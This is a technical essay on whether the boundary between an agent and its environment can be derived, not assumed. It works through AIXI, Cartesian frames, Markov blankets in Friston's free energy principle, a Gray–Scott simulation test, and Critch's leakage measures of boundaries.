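# Can the boundary between an agent and its world be defined rather than assumed?

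## The boundary that theories of agents assume

In decision theory, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some goal. Most formal theories of agents assume from the start that one part of the world is the agent and the rest is its environment, and that the two interact only through a fixed channel for observations and a fixed channel for actions. This division is called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter.

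The boundary between a chess program and its world is easy to draw because a programmer wrote both. Nobody drew such a boundary for a bacterium, a company, or a program running on hardware that it can alter. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI theory concerned with what agents are, therefore ask whether the boundary can be defined in terms that do not mention agents, such as statistical independence or the way a system responds to intervention.

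### Fixed channels

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, assumes the boundary in its basic object, the Markov decision process. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) defines this process as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma, d_0)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P$ for the probability of the next state given the current state and action, a reward rule $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution $d_0$ over starting states. A policy maps states to actions, and the best policy has the highest expected discounted reward. In a partially observable process (a POMDP), the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the state, but never the state itself, so its policy has to use the history of observations and actions. The problem statement fixes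 what the agent observes and which actions it can take, and it leaves no way for a policy to add an action or for an event in the environment to rewrite the policy.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general reinforcement learner, keeps this shape and drops the assumption that the agent knows which environment it faces. At step $k$, with a horizon at step $m$, it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

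The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs it on the actions and prints observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program whose output matches the history has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The square bracket adds up the reward, the sums average over possible observations and rewards, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step. The boundary is in the expression $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$, where the actions enter the environment from outside, as an argument. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

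Even in this setting, the boundary can be drawn in more than one place. Programs that learn Atari games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network, and Jiang points out that the shrinking may count as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The choice changes the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable future reward for each state and action. In his smallest example, there are two equally likely situations and a single action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, and its only hypothesis predicts 0.5. If the agent merges the situations, the environment has two states and the hypothesis is wrong about both. If the environment merges them, there is one state with a random reward, and the hypothesis correctly predicts the average. A standard theorem then guarantees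 a reward of at least 0.5 on the second description and only −0.5 on the first, although the learner does the same thing on both. Jiang's remedy is to restate the guarantee in terms that do not depend on the boundary, but this requires a learner that has already been identified, so it does not help to find one.

### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which is a function from his button presses to the pixels on his screen, and he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. These features are connected. For example, an environment much larger than the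 agent may contain copies of it, and then "my action" could mean the movement of one body or of all of them, depending on where the boundary of "me" is drawn.

Losing the channel breaks ordinary calculation as well. Suppose an agent may take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the other option it needs

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{ten}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and ten})}{P(\text{ten})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

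Alexei never meets this difficulty, since the game has a response to every button whether or not he presses it.

AIXI fits badly into such a world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that even a second AIXI in the environment causes problems, because AIXI is uncomputable and so falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers. Wyeth and Hutter study a repair, joint AIXI, which predicts a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation plus a reward), so that the agent's actions fall under the same laws as everything else. They test it on an environment where each percept copies the action before it. For some action sequences, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the true percepts falls to zero. Rescaling its predictions so that they sum to one restores learning in every deterministic environment. It is an open problem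 whether joint AIXI would ever generate the damaging sequences itself.

The repair changes what explains the actions but keeps the channels the same. Odd positions in the sequence still hold actions, and even positions still hold percepts. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the action and percept labels too, in a model where the agent is only some bits on the tape of the environment's computer. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions can be useful.

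Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) show in *The World Is Bigger!* how to recover the standard picture from physics of this sort. Their environment is a grid like Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. They pick one set of cells as input, one as internal state and one as output. If, over some number of steps, the internal cells' future depends only on themselves and the input cells, the arrangement is equivalent to a policy with memory facing a POMDP. Fixed channels can therefore arise in a world that has only local rules, but the proof takes the three sets of cells as given.

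### Frames describe a boundary without choosing it

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide a world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is a set of options for the agent, $E$ is a set of options for the environment, and the dot is a function $A \times E \to W$ that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. A small frame can be written as a matrix with agent options as rows, environment options as columns and worlds as entries.

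The matrix then determines the agent's inputs and outputs. In Garrabrant's original post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can *control* a property of the world if some row has the property in every column and another lacks it in every column. It can *observe* a property if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option that matches $a_0$ in worlds with the property and $a_1$ in worlds without it. No agent can both control and observe the same property (given at least one environment option), since it could then adopt a policy of making the property false whenever it is true, which is impossible.

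Suppose a thermostat is wired to a heater in a room. Three facts define a world: whether the room starts cold or warm, whether the thermostat's signal is on or off, and whether the heater gives heat. This makes eight possible worlds. The thermostat could follow any of four rules that map temperature to signal, and the heater any of four rules that map signal to heat. Here are three ways to divide the eight worlds.

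| Inside the boundary | Agent options | Environment options | Input (observable) | Output (controllable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 4 | 8 | Temperature | Signal |
| Heater | 4 | 8 | Signal | Heat |
| Thermostat and heater | 16 | 2 | Temperature | Heat |

The thermostat alone does not control the heat, because among the environment's options is a heater stuck on or stuck off. The heater alone cannot observe the temperature, because all it receives is the signal. The last row of the table needs a coarser description of the world, one that omits the signal, which is now internal wiring. The sixteen combinations then reduce to four:

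| | Room cold | Room warm |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | cold, heat | warm, heat |
| Never heat | cold, no heat | warm, no heat |
| Heat when cold | cold, heat | warm, no heat |
| Heat when warm | cold, no heat | warm, heat |

If the description includes the signal, temperature is, strictly speaking, no longer observable for the pair, because no combination gives heat in the cold and no heat in the warmth while sending the same signal in both. An agent's inputs can therefore depend on the level of description as well as on where the boundary is drawn.

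The definition gives no reason to choose one of these frames over another. Swapping the rows and columns of the last matrix gives another frame, in which the room is the agent. It has two options, controls its own starting temperature and has nothing to observe. The frames also assume free choice. A real thermostat occupies one row, and the other three rows describe thermostats with different wiring, so the real thermostat's physical history does not contain them.

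Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude from cases like this that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, whose first element is a boundary. They borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in which a person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick. They leave open how to pick a frame, though they suggest looking at which one best predicts or explains. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency then belongs to the observer's perspective and is not an objective feature of the system. Neither conclusion is fully supported. Even if many boundaries are possible, the choice is not arbitrary if some criterion ranks them. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they have no theorem that rules out such a criterion.

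### Measuring dependence

Most proposed criteria are based on how strongly two parts of the world depend on each other, and they use a few of the same tools from probability theory.

A *Markov chain* is a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Suppose a cold room has a 0.1 chance of being warm an hour later, and a warm room has a 0.8 chance of staying warm. A room that is cold now will be warm in two hours with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, whatever its temperature was yesterday.

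A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the thermostat, the graph is $T \to G \to H$, where $T$ is the temperature, $G$ the signal and $H$ the heat. Suppose the room is cold half the time, the signal is correct (on when cold, off when warm) with probability 0.9, and the heater matches the signal with probability 0.9. The probability that the room is cold, the signal is on and the heater is on is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The arrows also determine what happens under intervention. Seeing the signal on raises the probability that the room is cold from 0.5 to 0.9, but forcing the signal on by hand leaves it at 0.5, because doing so gives no information about the room.

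Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other. Heat has probability 0.82 in a cold room and 0.18 in a warm one, so the two are plainly related. But given that the signal is on, heat has probability 0.9 in either room. *Conditional mutual information* measures how far a case falls short of this:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}.$$

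Temperature and heat share 0.32 bits of information when the signal is unknown and 0 bits when it is known. Knowing more can also create dependence. Two independent fair coin tosses share no information, but once someone reveals whether they match, each result determines the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how badly a distribution $Q$ stands in for the true distribution $P$:

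$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If the heater follows its command nine times in ten and a model predicts five in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters. Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the average divergence that results when $Y$ is predicted from $Z$ alone, although $X$ is also available.

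The last concept is Judea Pearl's *Markov blanket*. In a causal graph, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, the rest of the graph gives no further information about the variable. If we add a mains switch $M$ with an arrow to the heater, the signal's blanket is temperature, heat and mains. The mains belongs in the blanket, even though no arrow joins it to the signal, because it gives information about the signal once heat is known. Suppose, leaving temperature aside, that the signal and the mains are each on half the time, independently, and that heat needs both. When there is no heat, the signal is on with probability 1/3. This probability drops to 0 if we learn that the mains is live, and rises to 1/2 if we learn that it is dead.

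*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) defines the blanket of a group of variables as the minimal set that makes the group independent of everything else. It notes that Pearl's version is a formal property of a graph, with no physical interpretation. The neuroscientist Karl Friston interpreted blankets as the boundaries of physical things. By itself, the formal definition gives a boundary only for a group of variables that someone has already chosen, and every variable in every causal graph has a blanket.

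### Four tests for a definition

A definition that derives the boundary must not mark the agent in advance. The usual information-theoretic model, the perception-action loop, does mark it, because it represents agent and environment as two interacting processes from the start. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) observes that nobody has formally justified doing so, and *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) instead looks for agents among the patterns inside a Markov chain. The choice of variables can also mark the agent, since a graph with a node called "thermostat" already partly separates the thermostat from its world. Garrabrant develops this point in a later post, *Boundaries vs Frames*, arguing that atoms may give a physical organism a ready list of parts to sort into inside and outside, but a gene or an algorithm has no such list.

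The criterion must also pick out few candidates. A system of twenty parts can be divided into inside and outside in $2^{20}$ ways, more than a million, so a criterion that half of them satisfy still leaves more than 500,000. Several nested boundaries would be acceptable, since a cell, an organ and an animal may each have one.

The definition has to allow for the fact that real boundaries leak and move. For example, sunlight warms a thermostat's casing, and a bacterium swims and replaces its own material. An exact condition on a fixed set of places, like the one Lewandowski and colleagues put on grid cells, fails if there is any stray influence, and it can't be used to track a pattern that moves across the grid.

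Finally, the definition must either exclude rocks or justify counting them as agents. A rock has a surface and persists, and Abel and colleagues note that one can credit it with the goal of rolling downhill. Physicists have taken both options. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires an agent to build a model and use it in later interactions, which rules out a number of physical systems. *Agency in Physics* (2020) defines an agent as any system with physical links that a given account neglects, so wind that compresses air by driving it down a mountainside can qualify, as can a person who compresses a gas with a piston. Markov blankets face the same choice. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) addresses the objection that one can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact. The term applies trivially if it covers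 any bounded, persisting structure that exchanges material with its surroundings, but if it requires inside and outside to be conditionally independent given the blanket, measurements can refute the claim that a system has one.

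## Markov blankets as the boundaries of physical things

Karl Friston proposes that any physical thing that persists has a Markov blanket, and that this blanket is its boundary. The proposal is part of his free energy principle, which describes persisting systems, from cells to brains, as if they were making inferences about their surroundings. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argues that if the parts of a system affect each other only over short distances, the states of distant parts must be conditionally independent, and these independencies create a blanket between inside and outside. Short-range physics would then determine the boundary, so nobody would have to draw it.

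### Four kinds of state

Friston sorts the variables that describe the world into four groups. External states are the environment ($E$), and internal states are the system's interior, or viscera ($V$). Between them lie sensory states, which form the passive boundary ($P$), and active states, which form the active boundary ($A$). The letters are those of Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher whose own theory of boundaries uses the same four parts. The groups change over time as follows:

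$$\dot E = f_E(E,P,A) + \omega_E \qquad \dot P = f_P(E,P,A) + \omega_P$$
$$\dot A = f_A(P,A,V) + \omega_A \qquad \dot V = f_V(P,A,V) + \omega_V$$

A dot means a rate of change, each $f$ is some function, and each $\omega$ is independent random noise. The first line does not contain $V$ and the second does not contain $E$, so the environment can affect the interior only through $P$, and the interior can affect the environment only through $A$. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) applies this partition to a single cell. The cell's contents are internal, its surface membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath the membrane, which move the cell, are active.

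$P$ and $A$ together are a Markov blanket if

$$p(V, E \mid P, A) = p(V \mid P, A)\; p(E \mid P, A).$$

Friston's further claim concerns a quantity called variational free energy:

$$F = -\log p(P,A) + D\big(q(E)\,\|\,p(E \mid P,A)\big).$$

The first term is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. The second is the KL divergence between $q(E)$, a distribution over external states that the internal states are supposed to encode, and the true distribution given the blanket. If internal and active states change in ways that lower $F$, the interior looks as if it models the outside and acts to avoid surprises. All of this presupposes a blanket, so the question of boundaries depends on the step from the equations of motion to conditional independence.

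### Histories and snapshots

"Independent given the blanket" can mean that the whole history of the inside is independent of the whole history of the outside, given the whole history of the blanket. It can also mean that the current state of the inside is independent of the current state of the outside, given the current state of the blanket, once the system has reached a *steady state*, in which the probabilities of its states no longer change. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, hold that systems with no direct link between inside and outside have the first kind of independence but usually lack the second.

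A chain of three variables shows the difference. Let $s$ be the temperature outdoors, $b$ the temperature of a wall and $z$ the temperature of the room behind it, each measured from its average:

$$ds = -s\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_s$$
$$db = (s-b)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_b$$
$$dz = (b-z)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_z$$

Each variable decays at rate 1 and receives its own random noise ($dW$) of equal strength. The outdoors drives the wall and the wall drives the room, with no influence in the other direction. Because the outdoors affects the room only through the wall, the histories of the outdoors and the room are independent given the wall's full history, just as heat and temperature were independent given the thermostat's signal.

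For the snapshot we need the covariances in the steady state. They follow from setting the rate of change of each average product to zero. For $s$ and $b$, for example, the average of $sb$ changes at a rate of $\langle s^2\rangle - 2\langle sb\rangle$, so $\langle sb\rangle$ is half of $\langle s^2\rangle$. In matrix form this is the Lyapunov equation, $J\Sigma + \Sigma J^{\top} + 2I = 0$, where $J$ holds the coefficients of the three equations and $I$ is the identity matrix. The solution, in the order $s, b, z$, is

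$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/2 & 3/2 & 7/8 \\ 1/4 & 7/8 & 15/8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance between $s$ and $z$ that remains once we know $b$ is

$$\frac14 - \frac{(1/2)(7/8)}{3/2} = \frac{6}{24} - \frac{7}{24} = -\frac{1}{24}.$$

These variables are Gaussian, so they are conditionally independent only if this number is zero. The wall's present temperature is therefore not a blanket between the outdoors and the room.

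The result is negative because the room lags behind the wall. Suppose that we know the wall's temperature now. If it is hot outside, the wall is probably warming up, so it was probably cooler a while ago, and the room is probably cooler too. We can check this by calculation. Given $b$ now, the covariance between $s$ now and $b$ at a time $\tau$ ago is $-\tau e^{-\tau}/6$. The wall's past temperatures affect the room with weight $e^{-\tau}$, and integrating the product over all $\tau$ gives $-1/24$ again. The wall's present temperature does not determine whether it is rising or falling, and the temperatures outside and in the room both carry some information about that.

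The outdoors and the room share about 0.024 bits, but only about 0.001 bits once the state of the wall is known, so the wall screens off roughly 95% of the shared information.

Now suppose that influence runs equally in both directions:

$$ds = (-s + \tfrac12 b)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_s$$
$$db = (\tfrac12 s - b + \tfrac12 z)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_b$$
$$dz = (\tfrac12 b - z)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_z$$

(With couplings of 1 instead of ½, the feedback would make the temperatures grow without limit.) The covariance of $s$ and $z$ is now 1/2, each has a covariance of 1 with $b$, and the variance of $b$ is 2. Given $b$, the covariance of $s$ and $z$ is $1/2 - (1 \times 1)/2 = 0$, so the wall's present state is an exact blanket. The same holds for any symmetric couplings with equal noise, because the inverse of the covariance matrix is then $-J$, which has a zero wherever two variables have no direct link. *Bayesian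 Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) shows that, for Gaussian variables, a blanket is equivalent to a block of zeros in this inverse matrix.

But the symmetric system fails the test on histories. *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (Sakthivadivel, 2026) proves that a boundary's history screens the inside from the outside only if its log-likelihood splits into one term for the outside and another for the inside. In the symmetric system, the wall responds to the sum of $s$ and $z$, and its log-likelihood contains the term $-\tfrac18\int s\,z\,dt$, which does not split. The wall's history reveals roughly how hard its two neighbours pushed in total, so if one pushed less, the other probably pushed more. The two coins in the previous section became dependent in the same way once someone revealed whether they matched.

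Beck and Ramstead infer that the inside and outside have independent histories solely from the absence of a direct link between them. This example shows that such an absence is not enough when a single boundary variable responds to both sides. Friston's four-part partition avoids the problem because $P$ does not respond to $V$ and $A$ does not respond to $E$.

| System | Independent given the boundary's present state? | Independent given the boundary's history? |
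|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | No | Yes |
| Symmetric coupling through one variable | Yes | No |
| Friston's partition, with separate $P$ and $A$ | Usually not | Yes, if noise and starting states are independent |

Accounts of the theory such as *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) now use probabilities over histories as well as over states. This makes blankets easier to obtain but creates two problems. First, the conditioning includes the future. The wall's behavior at noon helps to reveal how warm it was outside at eleven, so the full history contains information that nothing in the system has at eleven. Second, blankets become too common to identify any particular thing. In a row of ten variables, each driving the next, the history of any of the eight in the middle separates those before it from those after it. Beck and Ramstead accept that a blanket indicates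 a possible way to divide a system in two "and nothing else".

### How often steady-state blankets occur

The original argument from short-range forces concerned steady states, and most of the mathematical criticism is about these. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems with Friston's partition and weak coupling. They calculated the entry of the inverse covariance matrix that links $E$ to $V$, which has to be zero for a blanket:

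$$H_{EV} \approx -\frac{1}{4\sigma^2}\left(C_{EP}\,C_{VP}^{\top} + C_{EA}\,C_{VA}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $C_{XY}$ is the strength with which $Y$ drives $X$, and $\sigma^2$ sets the amount of noise. The first product is non-zero when sensory states drive both the environment and the interior, and the second is non-zero when active states drive both. Friston's equations allow both cases. An exact blanket therefore requires either that the products cancel by coincidence or that the system has a special arrangement, such as perfectly symmetric coupling. Aguilera and colleagues consider such symmetry highly unusual for living things, which depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings to stay different from them.

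Their formula does allow approximate blankets when coupling is weak, and the same holds for the wall. If we replace the couplings in the one-way chain by a number $c$, the remaining covariance is $-c^4/(16 + 8c^2)$, so halving the couplings makes it twelve times smaller. But weak coupling is an awkward condition for a theory of agents, since it means that the agent barely senses or affects its environment.

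Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the theory used two definitions of a blanket. One requires the equations of motion to have no direct link between inside and outside, and the other requires conditional independence in the steady state. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither implies the other. The one-way chain already shows that the links can be missing while the dependence remains. For the reverse case, consider two variables that drive each other directly:

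$$ds = (z - s)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_s \qquad dz = (-s - z)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dW_z$$

Here $z$ raises $s$ exactly as strongly as $s$ lowers $z$, so the effects on their covariance cancel. At any moment in the steady state the two are independent, even though they affect each other directly. A search for steady-state independence could therefore place a boundary in the middle of a tightly connected mechanism.

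The state of the pair in this example tends to rotate around the origin, a motion called solenoidal flow. Some later versions of the free energy principle rule out such flow between certain groups of variables. Biehl and colleagues show that, together with the missing links, this restriction also stops $P$ from driving $V$ directly and $A$ from driving $E$. The four groups then form a line, $E - P - A - V$, in which sensory information reaches the interior only through the active states. They doubt that the labels "sensory" and "active" still make sense there. This is a serious problem for deriving an agent's boundary, because the assumption that secures the blanket also removes the separate input and output channels that made the blanket look like such a boundary.

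Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply to Aguilera and colleagues and agree that missing links do not generally produce a blanket. They then work out when they do. If circulation occurs only within $\{E,P\}$ and within $\{A,V\}$, a linear system has a blanket exactly when

$$Q_{EP}\,H_{PV} = 0,$$

where $Q$ describes the circulation and $H$ is the inverse covariance matrix. Each entry of this product is a sum over the sensory variables. In a large system whose parts interact only with their neighbours, they argue, both matrices consist mostly of zeros. The non-zero entries of one then rarely line up with those of the other, and the chance that the product vanishes approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

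This is a more careful version of Friston's argument from short-range forces, and it makes blankets plausible in large, spread-out systems such as tissues. But it assumes much of its conclusion, because it starts from an $H$ whose entries are mostly zero, and each zero means that a pair of variables is conditionally independent given all the rest. Heins and Da Costa say that whether this assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like, which they leave to future work.

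In a different reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that the derivations of Aguilera and colleagues are largely correct and that the version of the theory about states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but conjectures that the version about histories restores the theory's explanatory power. Sakthivadivel has also defended "weak" blankets, which screen only approximately, and the 2026 paper measures what a blanket fails to screen by the conditional mutual information between the two histories. By such a measure, the wall in the one-way chain is a good but imperfect blanket. The measure allows for leaks, but it does not settle how small a leak must be for a set of variables to count as a boundary.

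### Blankets in the model and in the world

A different criticism would apply even if the mathematics were flawless. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, a formal property of a graph, from Friston blankets, the supposed boundaries of physical things. They argue that the literature moves from one to the other as if the sound mathematics of Pearl blankets guaranteed that Friston blankets exist.

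The thermostat of the previous section illustrates the gap. There, the signal's blanket was the temperature, the heat and the mains switch. If a modeller adds a variable for the current in the wire that carries the signal to the heater, the blanket becomes the temperature and the current. The boundary has moved, although the device is unchanged. To say which blanket is real, we need a further premise about which variables are the right ones. Bruineberg and colleagues pose this as a dilemma: either a blanket remains a modelling tool and doesn't settle where organisms or minds end, or the answer depends on extra metaphysical premises but is credited to the mathematics.

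The dilemma is a problem for any attempt to infer boundaries from a diagram, but less so for a claim about measured quantities, because measurements can refute such a claim.

Vicente Raja and colleagues, in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), worry that in practice nobody takes this risk. As John Pearson summarises their argument in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?*, someone who imposes a blanket after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference. The theory then becomes hard to falsify, because a researcher who has already seen the behaviour can keep trying partitions until one fits.

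Jakob Hohwy had used Markov blankets to argue that the mind ends at the edge of the nervous system. The philosopher Andy Clark replied in 2017 that living things have many blankets and that these shift over time, so the concept does not pick out one fixed boundary of the mind. A spider's web or a person's notebook might fall inside one blanket and outside another.

Supporters of the theory mostly accept this but deny that it is a defect. *The Markov blankets of life* describes living things as blankets made of blankets. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs and organs form organisms, and each level has its own blanket. According to *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, a boundary in space is a kind of statistical boundary that arises when the strength of interactions depends on position. Beck and Ramstead go further with an algorithm that relabels the parts, so that a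 blanket can be made of different material from one moment to the next.

Nested boundaries are acceptable, but this defence explains only blankets that nest in an orderly way. The row of ten variables above has eight blankets and no levels of organisation, and the definition does not distinguish those eight from a cell membrane. In 2013 Friston suggested a further criterion, that a biological blanket's own states change slowly and have low entropy. This did not settle whether such blankets screen off the inside from the outside at all, and for a long time researchers answered that question only for simple linear systems.

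### A test on spots that reproduce

Pearson's preprint, dated October 2026, tests the idea on the Gray–Scott model, a simulation of two chemicals that diffuse across a surface. One, the substrate, is supplied at a steady rate. The other, the activator, turns substrate into more of itself and decays. Under the right conditions, the activator gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. The model is a good place to look for the blankets that Friston predicts because the spots look like simple organisms, all forces between them are short-range, and the equations are fully known.

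Pearson had to decide what counts as inside, outside and boundary. A program finds each spot by marking the regions where the activator is concentrated and separating those that touch. The interior is the average activator concentration in the core of the spot, at least half a radius from its edge. The exterior is the average concentration in a ring just outside the spot. The ring is 24 pixels wide, and a typical spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. The boundary, or blanket, is the net diffusive flux of substrate into the spot and of activator out of it.

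Across about 96,000 observations of spots in one long run, more activator inside a spot tends to go with less just outside it (correlation −0.24). After Pearson uses linear regression to subtract what can be predicted about each from the flux, the correlation is −0.19. The flux therefore removes about 38% of the shared variance (the square of the correlation), while a proper blanket would remove nearly all of it. In three large sets of separate runs, the flux removed between 38% and 40%. Controlling for crowding, age and variation between spots did not explain the rest.

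Correlation captures only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Known about the boundary | Information shared by interior and exterior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 nats |
| Concentration of both chemicals | 0.061 nats |

Knowing the flux makes the interior and exterior more dependent. Pearson attributes this to the flux being a *collider*, a common effect of two causes. Chemicals diffuse from high concentration to low, so the flux depends on the difference between the two sides. For a given flux, a higher concentration inside means a higher concentration outside. Once the flux is known, knowing one side helps to predict the other, as with the coins and the symmetric wall.

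Part of the failure thus comes from choosing flux as the blanket, although exchange across a surface is an intuitive way to describe a boundary. The concentration at the edge is a fairer candidate because one side can act on the other through it, but conditioning on it lowers the dependence between the two sides by only about a fifth.

Pearson then tried thicker boundaries. The blanket now included average concentrations in a band around the spot, and the exterior was a ring beyond the band. As a control, he repeated the measurement on disks of the same size in the gaps between spots.

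| Width of band | Spots | Empty disks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels (flux only) | 0.173 nats | 0.217 nats |
| 8 pixels | 0.092 nats | 0.018 nats |
| 16 pixels | 0.032 nats | −0.008 nats |
| 24 pixels | 0.000 nats | −0.006 nats |

(The small negative values are estimation error. The first value for spots is higher than the 0.130 nats above because Pearson calculated the exterior average differently here.)

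A band about one radius thick screens the spot from what lies beyond it. To that extent Friston was right that short-range forces produce blankets, and so were the defenders who said to expect blankets with some thickness. But the empty disks have blankets too, and thinner ones, because this kind of screening is a property of the chemical field and occurs around any patch of the surface, with or without a spot. A thick band therefore doesn't mark out an organism in this system, and the thin boundary that would do so doesn't screen. The spots differ from the empty disks only in that their influence reaches about 8 pixels further.

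The use of averages weakens the positive result for the thick band, because averages can be independent while the full patterns behind them are not. The negative result for thin boundaries does not have this problem. Averaging can only lose information, so if the averages for the interior and exterior are dependent given the flux, the full interior and exterior must be at least as dependent given the same flux. Crude measurements of the two sides therefore cannot explain the negative result, provided that the way the program outlines each spot does not itself create the dependence. However, two numbers are a very coarse description of a whole edge, and a more detailed description might screen the interior from the exterior better.

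Pearson also tested only single moments, and a spot's boundary might screen much better given its history, as the wall did in the one-way chain. The Gray–Scott equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's argument assumes random fluctuations.

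## Measuring a boundary by how much it leaks

Exact blankets are rare, so a workable definition has to specify how far a boundary may fall short of one. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, measures the shortfall as the information that gets past the boundary in a single time step. He defines a living system by four clauses: (1) it is a part of the world; (2) it has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the viscera, from everything else; (3) the boundary consists of active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward; and (4) the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four clauses true. The fourth clause needs its own formal treatment, but the first three are enough to measure a boundary.

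### Factoring the world

Critch models the world as a Markov chain. Its state at time $t$, written $W_t$, contains every detail of the world and is not a simplified model. He then factors the state into viscera, boundary and environment, and factors the boundary into an active and a passive part:

$$W \;\cong\; V \times A \times P \times E.$$

The active boundary $A$ contains the features that the viscera mainly control, and the passive boundary $P$ contains those that the environment mainly controls. The factoring must be lossless, which means that states of the world correspond one-to-one with combinations of states of $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$. For example, a world of four on-off switches has sixteen states and can be factored by assigning one switch to each part. A world with seven states has only trivial factorings, because seven is prime. The factors are features of the world and do not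 have to occupy separate regions of space.

The boundary separates inside from outside if four of the sixteen possible arrows from one time step to the next are missing, or nearly so.

| Next state of | May depend on the present | Must not depend on the present |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ and $A$ | $V$, $A$, $P$ | $E$ |
| $P$ and $E$ | $A$, $P$, $E$ | $V$ |

Friston's equations have the same pattern, but Critch builds it from Pearl's causal graphs because he finds Friston's writings unclear about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. Critch's world changes in discrete steps, so influence takes at least two steps to cross the boundary, one to reach it and another to pass beyond it.

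### Infiltration and exfiltration

Two quantities measure how nearly absent the missing arrows are:

$$\text{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$
$$\text{Exfil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Infiltration is how much information the environment adds to a prediction of the next viscera and active boundary, given the present viscera and both parts of the boundary. Exfiltration is how much information the viscera add to a prediction of the next passive boundary and environment, given the present environment and both parts of the boundary. Agg combines the values for different times into one number, and Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The choice matters when a boundary ruptures briefly. If 1 bit leaks in one step out of a thousand and nothing leaks in the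 rest, the maximum is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits.

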